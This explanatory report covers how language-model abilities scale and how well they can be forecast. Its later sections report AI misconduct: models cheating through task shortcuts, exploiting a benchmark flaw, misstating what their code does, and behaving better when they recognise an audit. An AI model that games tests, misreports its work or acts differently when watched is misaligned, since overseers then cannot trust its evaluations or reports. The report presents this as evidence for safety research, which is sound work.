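Their formula understates how often a model gets a whole answer right, because it treats errors as independent, which they acknowledge is not true. A model that has misread a question may get most of the answer wrong, and one that has understood it may get everything right. If every answer were either entirely right or entirely wrong, a model with *p* = 0.90 would give flawless answers 90% of the time, whatever their length. Real models fall somewhere between that and the formula's 0.003%. The same multiplication applies to long chains of actions, except that an agent can sometimes notice a mistake and undo it.

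### Thresholds in loss

If scoring caused every jump, a score without a cut-off would remove them all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps that remain under such a score. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, regardless of size.

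On eight of the tasks, including reading comprehension and common sense, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than chance until loss reached about 2.2, after which scores climbed gradually. Those four were two broad exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and two sets of school mathematics problems. Du and colleagues also rescored the exams by the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which has no cut-off, and scores still stayed flat until loss reached about 2.2 and then rose.

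They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. With four options, equal probabilities give 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, while complete confidence in a wrong answer gives 2. A weak model can therefore improve just by becoming less sure of its mistakes. The models did improve in this way before the threshold, but none scored better than 0.75 until after it. This weakens a result from Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice scores disappeared under the Brier score. Some of that smooth improvement may have come from the models becoming less confident in wrong answers without getting better at picking the right one.

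A threshold in loss is also a threshold in size. With the amount of data fixed, the scaling law reduces to L(*N*) = L∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α, where L∞ is the floor for that amount of data and *N*₀ is a constant. An ability that appears at loss η then needs at least

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

parameters. With the value of 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for α, an ability whose threshold lies half as far above the floor needs nearly eight times as many parameters. Small differences in difficulty can thus put two abilities several generations of models apart.

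The evidence for thresholds has limits. Du and colleagues applied the smoother scores only to the two exams, so strict scoring could still explain the bend in the mathematics results, where a model must get the final answer exactly right. On the exams, scores rise steadily after the bend rather than leaping. The figure of 2.2 also depends on their tokenizer and training text, so forecasters can't look for the same figure on another company's loss curve.

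Researchers disagree about why the exam scores stay flat for so long. One explanation is that a model must first learn to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, and until then its knowledge of law or chemistry doesn't raise its score. But Du and colleagues used a similar format for their reading-comprehension questions, and those scores rose from the start. They think the exams are simply harder, because the questions require broad knowledge, whereas a reading test supplies the passage that contains the answer.

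### Abrupt changes during training

Researchers have also seen abilities appear abruptly within a single training run. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny transformer of about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of arithmetic. In their main example, the network learned division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. They trained it on half of the equations, with every number replaced by an arbitrary symbol, and tested it on the other half.

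Within 1,000 training steps (adjustments of the parameters), the network correctly answered nearly all the equations it had trained on. It made almost no progress on unseen equations until about 100,000 steps, and was close to perfect on them only near 1,000,000. The team named this delayed improvement grokking. Scoring that requires every token of a long answer to be right cannot explain the delay, because each answer is a single symbol. The loss on unseen equations was not steadily improving meanwhile either. It rose from about 100 steps until about 100,000, then fell.

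The network appears to have replaced memorized answers with a rule. When Power and colleagues mapped the internal representations of a network that had learned addition modulo 97, they found the numbers arranged in a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training, let the network generalize from less data. On one task, the network needed less than half as many examples with weight decay as with most other adjustments.

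Grokking is an extreme case, and Power and colleagues chose conditions that bring it out. By step 100,000 the network had gone through its few thousand equations roughly 11,000 times, whereas a language model sees most of its training text once or a few times. When the network had more equations to learn from, its scores on seen and unseen equations rose closer together in time. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and needed an unusual training set-up. A logarithmic axis also makes the climb look more sudden than it was, since it lasted from step 100,000 to step 1,000,000, nine times as long as the wait before it. Still, the experiment shows that a flat score can come before complete success, even when the network, the data and the task stay the same.

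A similar change happens in ordinary language models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied how transformers learn to use earlier text to predict later text, the skill behind GPT-3's translations from examples. An attention head is a part of a transformer that picks out earlier tokens to use. An induction head is an attention head that works with another head in an earlier layer to continue repeated patterns. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again. The earlier head has already marked each word with the word before it, so "Dursley" is marked with "Mrs". The induction head looks for a word marked with "Mrs", finds "Dursley" and raises the probability that it comes next. This method works for any pair of words, even a pair that never occurred together in training. But it makes the model's prediction worse when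 the story first mentions "Mrs Potter".

The team measured this skill as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, then rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. Loss has no cut-off, so strict scoring cannot have caused the jump.

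For small models, the team showed that induction heads cause the improvement. One-layer models cannot form the pair of heads and never gained the skill. When the team changed the architecture so that each token carried information about the previous token from the start, one-layer models gained the skill and deeper models gained it sooner. Removing the induction heads from small trained models removed most of the skill. For large models, the evidence is only that the two changes coincide. The team had just 15 snapshots of each large training run, so another change in the same period could be responsible.

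Experiments on simpler tasks strengthen the causal case. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small network first guessed between the two labels it was shown, and then its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99% as its induction heads formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a network using 19 quantities, three of which make up an induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the network learned in almost the same way, and slightly faster. The learning is probably abrupt because the two heads are of little use for this task until both are in place.

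Such changes are hard to see in the overall loss curve. Induction heads leave a small visible bump because they affect the prediction of so many words, but Olsson and colleagues point out that an ability like arithmetic would have a microscopic effect on the same curve. Total loss can therefore fall smoothly even while many sudden changes occur within the model. But these experiments do not directly explain jumps between models of different sizes. Induction heads form after roughly the same amount of text in small and large models, and OpenAI trained all eight GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, long past that point.

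### Chance differences between training runs

Training a large model is expensive, so a graph of ability against size usually shows one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the training at each size, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

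At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher with one run per size would probably see a sudden new ability. Suppose the chance of success is 20%, 50% and 80% at three successive sizes. A researcher who does one run at each size then has a 64% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, and a 20% chance of seeing a success at one size followed by a failure at a larger one.

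Part of the change was abrupt even across hundreds of runs. No network with one or two layers learned to add longer numbers, but some with three layers did. So there is a minimum size, but it can be well below the size at which most runs succeed. A model that fails may be too small, or the run may just have been unlucky.

Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a smooth measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer, and still found the two groups. This is evidence against the view that better scoring makes every jump disappear, and against the idea, common in discussions of emergence, that an ability arrives at a particular size.

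Larger models are too expensive to train hundreds of times, so the team approximated repeated training. They took Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight language models, and replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then trained the models further on mixtures of web text and MMLU questions, repeating the process 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, runs of the 500-million-parameter model split into one group that scored near 0% and another that scored at least 25%, the score for guessing. Runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model always scored about 25% or more. Scores near zero mean that the model did not answer in the required format, so much of this split reflects format rather than knowledge of the subjects.

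Nobody has shown that chance matters this much in a full-scale training run. Many of the networks were tiny, and the Qwen experiment tested whether damaged models could recover an ability. The results of Du and colleagues give a weak reason to doubt that chance matters as much at full scale. The three models they trained past the threshold all followed the same curve on the exams despite their very different sizes, but three runs are too few to settle the matter. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues do show that a jump on a graph with one run per size can come from a gradual change in the odds that a run learns the ability.

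### Whether a jump is emergence

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, object to calling any of these jumps emergence based on scores alone. In their field, a system has an emergent property when a new, much shorter description can predict its behavior without the underlying details. For example, engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and density, without tracking individual molecules. The change need not be sudden. They list several signs of emergence, including a new internal organization that comes with size, compressed internal representations, and an ability to apply what the system has learned to different tasks. Researchers can check most of these only by looking inside the model.

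Krakauer and colleagues also reject the comparison with physical phase transitions, such as water freezing. Temperature is a single number, whereas "scale" on a graph of AI abilities stands for billions of parameters and a vast body of human writing. Training also adjusts each of a model's parameters individually to fit its data, while water molecules follow the same simple rules when they form ice as they did before. They compare a jump in score to a program that starts working when a programmer adds the last missing piece, which is an abrupt improvement but not one they would call emergent.

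The philosopher Vladimír Havlík takes the opposite view in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). He argues that the abilities belong to the network as a whole and nobody can derive them from its individual neurons, and that disputes about scoring and loss thresholds miss this main point. He cites a finding that changing one initial parameter by a ten-billionth can alter the trained network as much as starting again with entirely new values, which fits the differences between random seeds. But such sensitivity shows only that the outcome is hard to predict, and an unpredictable system need not have the simpler higher-level description that Krakauer and colleagues require.

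Some of the changes inside networks come close to meeting that requirement. The short rule "find the last time this word appeared and repeat what followed" predicts what an induction head does without reference to any parameters. The circle in the network that learned modular addition is another candidate. The evidence described here for GPT-3's sums consists only of scores and losses, so whether its ability to do them is emergent by this standard remains an open question.

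For someone who needs the sums done, 80% is the same improvement under either definition. The objection matters more when a score is used to judge how a model will do on other tasks. Krakauer and colleagues describe several abilities that researchers had called emergent but that proved unreliable in later tests outside the original benchmark. A model that has learned a general rule for addition should be able to add longer numbers, while one that has memorized many examples or found a shortcut may not. A jump in scores on a three-digit test doesn't show which of these the model has done.

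## Whether small models foretell what large ones do

A full-sized training run costs too much to repeat for every new idea, so developers experiment on small models and extrapolate. Loss is the easiest quantity to predict this way. Specific abilities are harder to predict, and conduct is harder still. Conduct means how a model tends to use its abilities, including whether it cheats on a task or lies about its work.

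### Predicting loss

Many researchers distrust scaling laws from models below about 100 million parameters, because such laws have often failed for larger ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether the size of the models caused these failures. They fitted the same kind of formula as Hoffmann and colleagues to models of only 4 to 34 million parameters, the smallest of which train in under an hour on a single chip. They then compared its predictions with the actual losses of models with up to 268 million parameters.

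The outcome depended on how thoroughly the team tuned each model's hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment). They tried random combinations of settings at each size and kept the best. With 4 combinations per size, the losses showed no scaling law. With 16, the pattern was too noisy to fit reliably. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly. It predicted the larger models accurately only with 256. Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable law. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error on the test model by 98%, but the law was recognizable even without this step.

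Small models need so much tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of including such a combination at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. This tolerance is loose, because if a token averages four characters, 0.1 bits per character is almost 0.28 nats per token, more than five times the gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

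Poor settings can only raise a model's loss above the best it could reach. Too little tuning therefore makes small models look worse than they are, and it affects the smallest ones most. Even a curve that is visible through the noise will tend to look too steep, so the forecast for a large model will be too optimistic.

The number of tries needed depends on how many settings really matter. Lourie and colleagues estimate that the expected error from imperfect tuning shrinks as

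$$\text{error} \propto M^{-2/\gamma}$$

where *M* is the number of tries and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. If γ is 1, doubling the tries cuts the error to a quarter. If γ is 4, doubling them removes only 29% of it. In the team's experiments, γ fell towards 1 as the models grew, which makes large models much more forgiving.

These results help explain why the compute rules of 2020 and 2022 disagreed. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that traced the disagreement to differences in method, such as how long the learning rate took to warm up and whether researchers retuned their settings at each model size. Such differences distort the results of small models most.

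### Why extrapolation magnifies small errors

The well-tuned law worked for models about eight times larger than those used to fit it. Longer extrapolations have a different problem. Small models' losses are so far above the floor of the loss curve that they provide very little information about where it is. A low floor with a slow decline fits these losses about as well as a high floor with a fast one.

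Two invented curves illustrate this. They are 1.7 + 2.0*x*^(−0.15) and 1.2 + 2.5*x*^(−0.1116), where *x* is compute as a multiple of the smallest run.

| Compute relative to the smallest run | Loss with a floor of 1.7 | Loss with a floor of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 8 | 3.16 | 3.18 |
| 64 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| 4,096 | 2.27 | 2.19 |
| 1 billion | 1.79 | 1.45 |

If training data grows in proportion to model size, going from 4 to 34 million parameters takes about 64 times the compute. The two curves differ by at most 0.02 over that range, so ordinary noise could hide the difference. At 4,096 times the smallest model's compute (268 million parameters), they are still less than 0.1 apart, and at a billion times, they are 0.34 apart. More runs at the same small sizes reduce the noise, but the evidence about the floor comes mainly from larger models, whose losses have begun to level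 off.

Lourie and colleagues saw the same effect in real data. They fitted the law several times to separate samples of small runs. The curves agreed well near the data, but their floors varied widely.

Uncertainty about the floor on the loss can change which design a forecast favors. The team compared two transformer designs, which normalize signals either before or after each main step of a layer. When each design had its own fitted floor, the extrapolation suggested that normalizing afterwards would eventually do better, at sizes beyond those the team had tested. When both designs shared one floor, normalizing beforehand remained better. The team preferred to normalize beforehand because this design did better at sizes close to those tested and was easier to tune. Other researchers had reached the same conclusion after nearly three years of work, while this comparison used less compute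 than training five models with a billion parameters each. Small experiments can therefore be a good way to choose between designs even when they can't reliably predict the loss of a model thousands of times larger.

A developer can also forecast the rest of a training run from its early results. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first 20% of the curve from each of hundreds of real training runs, along with the run's settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. On a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 is perfect, the best language model scored 0.66 on loss curves, and the best curve-fitting program, which used only the curve's values, scored 0.62. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting program 0.13. No method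 reliably identified failing runs in advance. Recent models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning, so the most predictable stage of training now determines less of the final result.

### Predicting abilities

OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) contains the best-known demonstration that small models can be used to predict a useful ability in a large one. While GPT-4 was still training, OpenAI recorded a forecast of its results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It based the forecast on models trained with at most about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

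Because pass-or-fail scoring can make steady progress look like a jump, OpenAI did not extrapolate the pass rate *p* directly. It used the average negative logarithm of *p*, which fell as a power of the compute *C*:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}[\ln p] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

Suppose −ln *p*, where *p* is the pass rate, starts at 4.6 and halves with each generation of models. The pass rate then goes from 1% to 10%, 32% and 56%. Someone who saw only the first two generations could predict the other two from the halving, even though the pass rate itself rises unevenly.

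OpenAI sorted the problems into groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the group OpenAI presented in detail and nearly as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest. The method uses the logarithm of the measured pass rate, which is undefined when a model fails every attempt at a problem. It can therefore forecast how fast an ability will improve once small models succeed occasionally, but not when the first success will come.

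Many tasks don't follow a simple curve even when small models have some success. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed 46 tasks from an earlier project that had trained models on several collections of text. They checked whether the score *y* on each task followed a simple function of the loss *x*:

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved this smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, rose suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate. Wei and colleagues had also found smooth improvement on only a minority of BIG-Bench tasks, though they used different criteria.

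Small changes in an experiment can alter the apparent trend. Lourie and colleagues could compare results on ten of the tasks with those of a second project, which used some of the same training text but different model designs and question formats. Three of the ten tasks showed clearly different patterns in the two projects. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction as loss fell in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second. One known difference is that the first project offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend was visible only in the first project, because the second project's models covered too narrow a range of losses to show it.

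The text used to measure loss also matters. The meta-analysis compares models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the models trained on RedPajama appear to improve sooner when loss is measured on C4, but the models trained on C4 appear to improve sooner when loss is measured on a collection of computer code. The models and their CoQA scores are the same in both comparisons, and only the horizontal axis differs. This is another reason for caution about OpenAI's loss curve, which depends on a sample of code.

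The 39% applies only to these 46 tasks and current methods. Some of the irregular tasks may look regular with a wider range of models or better measurement, as BoolQ did. Still, the result shows that a forecaster cannot assume a smooth trend for a new task without testing it, preferably on models not used to fit the curve.

This unpredictability is compatible with the finding that models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities. Lourie and colleagues (2026) argue that loss fully captures ability as long as the training data stays the same. A laboratory can then choose the architecture that reaches a given loss most cheaply, without knowing what a model with that loss will be able to do. Forecasting an ability also requires knowing the curve that relates loss to score, and that curve may bend at a loss no small model has reached. Developers also change their data between generations, and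 equal loss then no longer implies equal ability.

### Finding earlier signs of an ability

Researchers have tried to make abilities easier to predict by measuring something that changes before the score does.

In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used benchmark results from about a hundred existing public models to predict how stronger models would perform. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few underlying factors could summarize most of the differences between them. Within a family of models that share a recipe, these factors rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. The team then used weaker models to fit an S-shaped curve relating the factors to scores on a harder task, and extended the curve to stronger models. This curve starts flat, climbs and levels off, so it can describe a jump in scores if those of some weaker models have already begun to rise.

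The approach saves the cost of training a special series of models, and it draws on far more models than one laboratory could afford to train. But Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* that it needs many models that score clearly above chance. It is therefore little help with a new architecture, or with a test that every available model fails.

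In 2024, Snell and colleagues proposed a way to make the jump appear in smaller models. They fine-tuned these models, training them further on examples of the task they wanted to forecast. Models that had been guessing could then score above chance, and with more examples, even smaller models could do so. The team measured how the number of examples affected the model size at which the jump occurred, fitted a formula to the results, and used it to estimate where the jump would occur without fine-tuning.

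They tested the method on four benchmarks where larger models had already made the jump, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems. In some cases, it correctly predicted whether models with up to four times the compute would have the ability. That range would have been too short to predict the abilities of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which used about 14 times the compute of the next largest model in its family. The method also assumes that fine-tuning on examples and a larger training run lead to the same ability. If fine-tuning teaches a small model a shortcut that works only on similar questions, the estimate could be misleading.

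Patel and colleagues look for partial progress in models that still get the final answer wrong. A student who can't find a proof may still recognize the next step when reading one. The team applies this idea as follows:

1. It takes a worked solution to each problem, written by a human expert or a stronger model.
2. It feeds the solution to the model under study, which predicts each token from the ones before it. The model doesn't have to write an answer of its own.
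3. At each token, it records measures such as the model's uncertainty and whether the correct token is among its top five guesses.
4. It averages these measures, giving more weight to tokens that may be more informative, such as rare words or points where the model is unsure.

Ten measures and eight ways of weighting them give 80 possible proxies for ability. The team picks one or combines several, based on which worked best on data it already has, such as scores on other tests or earlier stages of the same training run.

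In one experiment, the team used a combination of proxies to predict how 18 reasoning models from six families would rank on difficult tests in mathematics, science and programming. It chose the combination on some tests and evaluated it on others. The predicted order had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Ranking the same models by their loss on web text gave only 0.36. This fits Ivanov's finding that scores can rise a lot at a fixed loss, since these models differed in their post-training as well as their pretraining.

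Lourie and colleagues consider loss a poor guide to choosing training text. Patel and colleagues used existing small models trained on 25 collections of text to try to predict which collections would produce the best models with a billion parameters. With about a hundred-thousandth of the larger models' compute, their best proxy picked the better of two collections more than 85% of the time. Matching that accuracy with ordinary test scores took over a tenth of the larger models' compute, because very small models score close to chance on the tests.

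The most direct test of forecasting used OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies saved throughout its training. Patel and colleagues fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and used them to predict test scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The errors below are in percentage points.

| Test | Error using proxies | Error using loss | Error using compute |
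|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten tests | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxies more than halved the average error, but they predicted best on only five of the ten tests. On ARC Easy and OpenBookQA, they missed by several points where another method was almost exact. On HellaSwag, all the curves fit the first 80,000 training steps well, but two missed the final score by about ten points.

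All these predictions concern one model at one size. The team has not shown that the curves for a small model also hold for a large one, or that they hold for agents that work over many steps. The tests in the table are multiple-choice, so they provide little evidence about tasks with long answers, where small errors multiply. The method also measures partial progress against a correct written solution, which does not exist for a scientific problem that nobody has solved.

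### When larger models do worse

A model's conduct is harder to forecast than its ability, partly because better prediction need not improve conduct. Models learn from human text that contains mistakes, lies and prejudice, and as they get better at predicting that text, they also get better at imitating these flaws. Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, an effect known as inverse scaling, and published the 11 winning tasks in 2023. In one task, the model was instructed to end a famous saying with an unusual word. Larger models were more likely to ignore the instruction and give the familiar ending, because they had learned the saying better.

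In another task, models had to judge whether a bet had been a good decision. Suppose someone pays $10 for a one-in-a-hundred chance to win $50 and happens to win. The bet was still a bad one. The examples in the prompt included only good bets that won and bad bets that lost, so they fitted both the correct rule, which compares the price with the average winnings, and a simpler rule, which looks only at the outcome. Small models followed neither rule and did no better than chance. Somewhat larger ones followed the simpler rule and gave the wrong answer more often than chance.

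Still larger models can learn the correct rule, and the score then rises again after falling. Wei and other researchers at Google tested the 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Scores on six of the tasks fell and then rose, and only four continued to fall. GPT-4 also reversed the decline on the task about bets. A forecaster who had extended the downward trend on the tasks where scores recovered would have been wrong about the direction of change as well as its size.

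Some of these tasks test ability, such as understanding that the question is not asking whether a bet paid off, while others test conduct, such as following instructions instead of repeating a saying. The contest rewarded people for finding unusual cases, so the 11 tasks show that reversals happen but not how common they are. In the reanalysis of 46 ordinary tasks, inverse scaling was one of several irregular patterns.

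### Alignment audits of four models

Post-training makes conduct even harder to extrapolate, because developers deliberately change how the model behaves. The clearest recent comparison by size comes from Anthropic. In his December article on pacing AI, Kaplan released the results of an automated audit of four Claude models post-trained as one cohort. The audit scores each model for misaligned behavior, such as acting against the intentions of its users or developers, and lower scores are better. According to 机器之心, the scores improved as the underlying pretrained models became larger and more capable. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

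The overall fall is about 16%. Kaplan's explanation is that a more capable pretrained model learns the general point of its alignment training, while a weaker one learns narrower lessons that carry over less well to new situations. The results fit this view, but there are only four of them, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. The score fell by 0.09 from Haiku to Sonnet and by 0.31 from Sonnet to Opus, so someone with results from only the two smaller models would have predicted too little improvement.

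He also reports that Fable 5.2, the largest model in the comparison and the one with the best score, showed the most awareness of being tested. An audit is meant to reveal how a model behaves in ordinary use, but a model that behaves better because it recognizes the audit can improve its score without improving its ordinary conduct. Fable 5.2's score is therefore the hardest to trust.

### Awareness of being tested

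Anthropic's recent models have shown more awareness of being tested with successive releases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from the company's audits, in which an investigator examines a model's internal activity as well as its words, and a second model rates the evidence from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that the audited model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a specific choice. The share of audit transcripts with such a rating was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

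These figures compare releases, which differ in training as well as size, so they don't give a scaling law for test awareness. Small models can also be aware that they are being tested. In October 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results from three staged scenarios, including one about blackmail, for Haiku 4.5, its small model at the time. According to the company's report, quoted by Willison (2025), the model often said it was being tested, as the larger Sonnet 4.5 had. Anthropic suspected that the model was also aware of the test when it didn't say so, and no longer trusted the scenarios to represent real situations.

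Small models can recognize some tests because the tests contain obvious clues. Greater capability may change how much that recognition affects behavior. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of a test but gives almost no estimate of the effect of that awareness.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured how often two closely related Claude models cheated on a task by taking a tempting shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the sentence and 53% with it. The sentence cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%.

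The effect on an audit could be large. If a model suspects a test in a share *a* of its audits, and misbehaves at rate *u* when it suspects nothing and *t* when it does, the audit measures

$$m = (1-a)\,u + a\,t$$

If *u* is 34%, *t* is 7% and *a* is 43%, for example, the audit finds misbehavior in 22% of cases, although the rate in ordinary use is 34%. If *a* rose from zero to 43% across a series of models, they would appear to improve by a third even if their conduct in ordinary use stayed the same. The correction for Claude is unknown, because these numbers come from different models and tests, and Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in some of the runs without the extra sentence.

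Other results in the same post also suggest that staged tests make Fable 5.2 look better behaved than it is. On a larger set of tasks designed to tempt models to cheat, it cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it also exploited an unintended flaw in an ordinary programming benchmark, and it sometimes said its solution used different numbers from those in its code. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5, and differs mainly in how well it avoids recognizable traps. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

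Developers can look for misconduct in a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, but this evidence may also become less reliable as models improve. 机器之心 reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became somewhat harder to read, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. A forecaster who compares misconduct across generations therefore has to check that the tests detect it equally well in each one.

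### Developing fixes on small models

Developers also want to know whether a remedy for bad behavior that works on a small model will work on a larger one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to develop such remedies for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods and tried each on a target model for about half an hour on one chip. They kept refining the methods that raised safety scores without much loss of general ability.

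The best methods did better than those from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is encouraging evidence that some lessons about conduct carry over to larger models, but 4.7 times is a short range. Among the GPT-3 models, it is roughly the step from 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, and the main improvement in three-digit addition came in the next step, to 175 billion.

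All ten problems were also well known and measurable in advance. A developer can't use a small model to test a remedy for behavior that appears only in larger ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that the relevant capabilities and propensities in its models "might change suddenly with scale", and that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

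## How fewer errors make much longer tasks possible

Models increasingly work as agents, taking many steps on a task, using tools and acting on the results. An agent that fixes a bug might read twenty files, change a line, run the program and try again when it crashes. As with long answers, the chance of a mistake grows with every step, which limits how long a task an agent can finish.

Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, steps are independent, and any error ruins the task. The agent then completes *n* steps with probability *s* = *p*ⁿ, so the longest task it can finish with success rate *s* is

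$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens the longest feasible task to about a third of its length, and requiring 99% shortens it to about a seventieth. When errors are rare, ln *p* is close to −(1 − *p*), so the task length at which success is 50% is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows tasks ten times as long. This growth looks explosive only when compared with accuracy, which rises by less than one percentage point between the first two rows of the table.

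*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. If the 50% length starts at one step and doubles with every generation of models, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%, a smaller gain each time.

Whether a person can leave an agent alone depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a job has 500 steps and would take a person 8 hours. Reviewing the agent's result takes 1 hour and catches every failure, and after a failure the person does the whole job by hand. If the agent succeeds with probability *s*, delegating takes 1 + 8(1 − *s*) hours on average, which saves time once *s* exceeds 12.5%. If an unnoticed failure does damage equivalent to 108 hours of work, skipping the review is worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of jobs fail.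 The agent needs about 99.6% accuracy per step for delegation with review to save time, and about 99.998% for skipping the review to be worthwhile. The difference is less than half a percentage point, but closing it requires a 200-fold cut in errors.

### Repairs, hard steps and clustered failures

Real agents can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes. If an agent repairs a fraction *c* of its errors in time, its effective error rate is (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). An agent that errs once in a hundred steps but repairs 90% of its errors has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps, instead of 69. That is as far as an agent that errs once in a thousand steps and repairs nothing. Programming suits agents partly because they can run the code and see whether it works, whereas they can't take back an email sent to the wrong customer.

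Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose a task has 1,000 easy steps, each with a 99.99% chance of success, and one hard step with a 50% chance. The agent finishes 45% of the time, and making the easy steps perfect would raise this only to 50%. To improve further, the agent has to get better at the hard step, and the general error rate is little help in predicting when that will happen.

Failures also cluster in some tasks more than others. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps in half its tasks and on 0.1% of steps in the other half, it finishes 64% of 100-step tasks and 18% of 1,000-step tasks. Someone who saw the 64% and assumed the same error rate for every task would predict only 1% at 1,000 steps. The actual figure is higher because the agent still finishes many of the long tasks in the easier half.

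### An experiment with a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which poor planning and missing knowledge could not cause failures. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested seven open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

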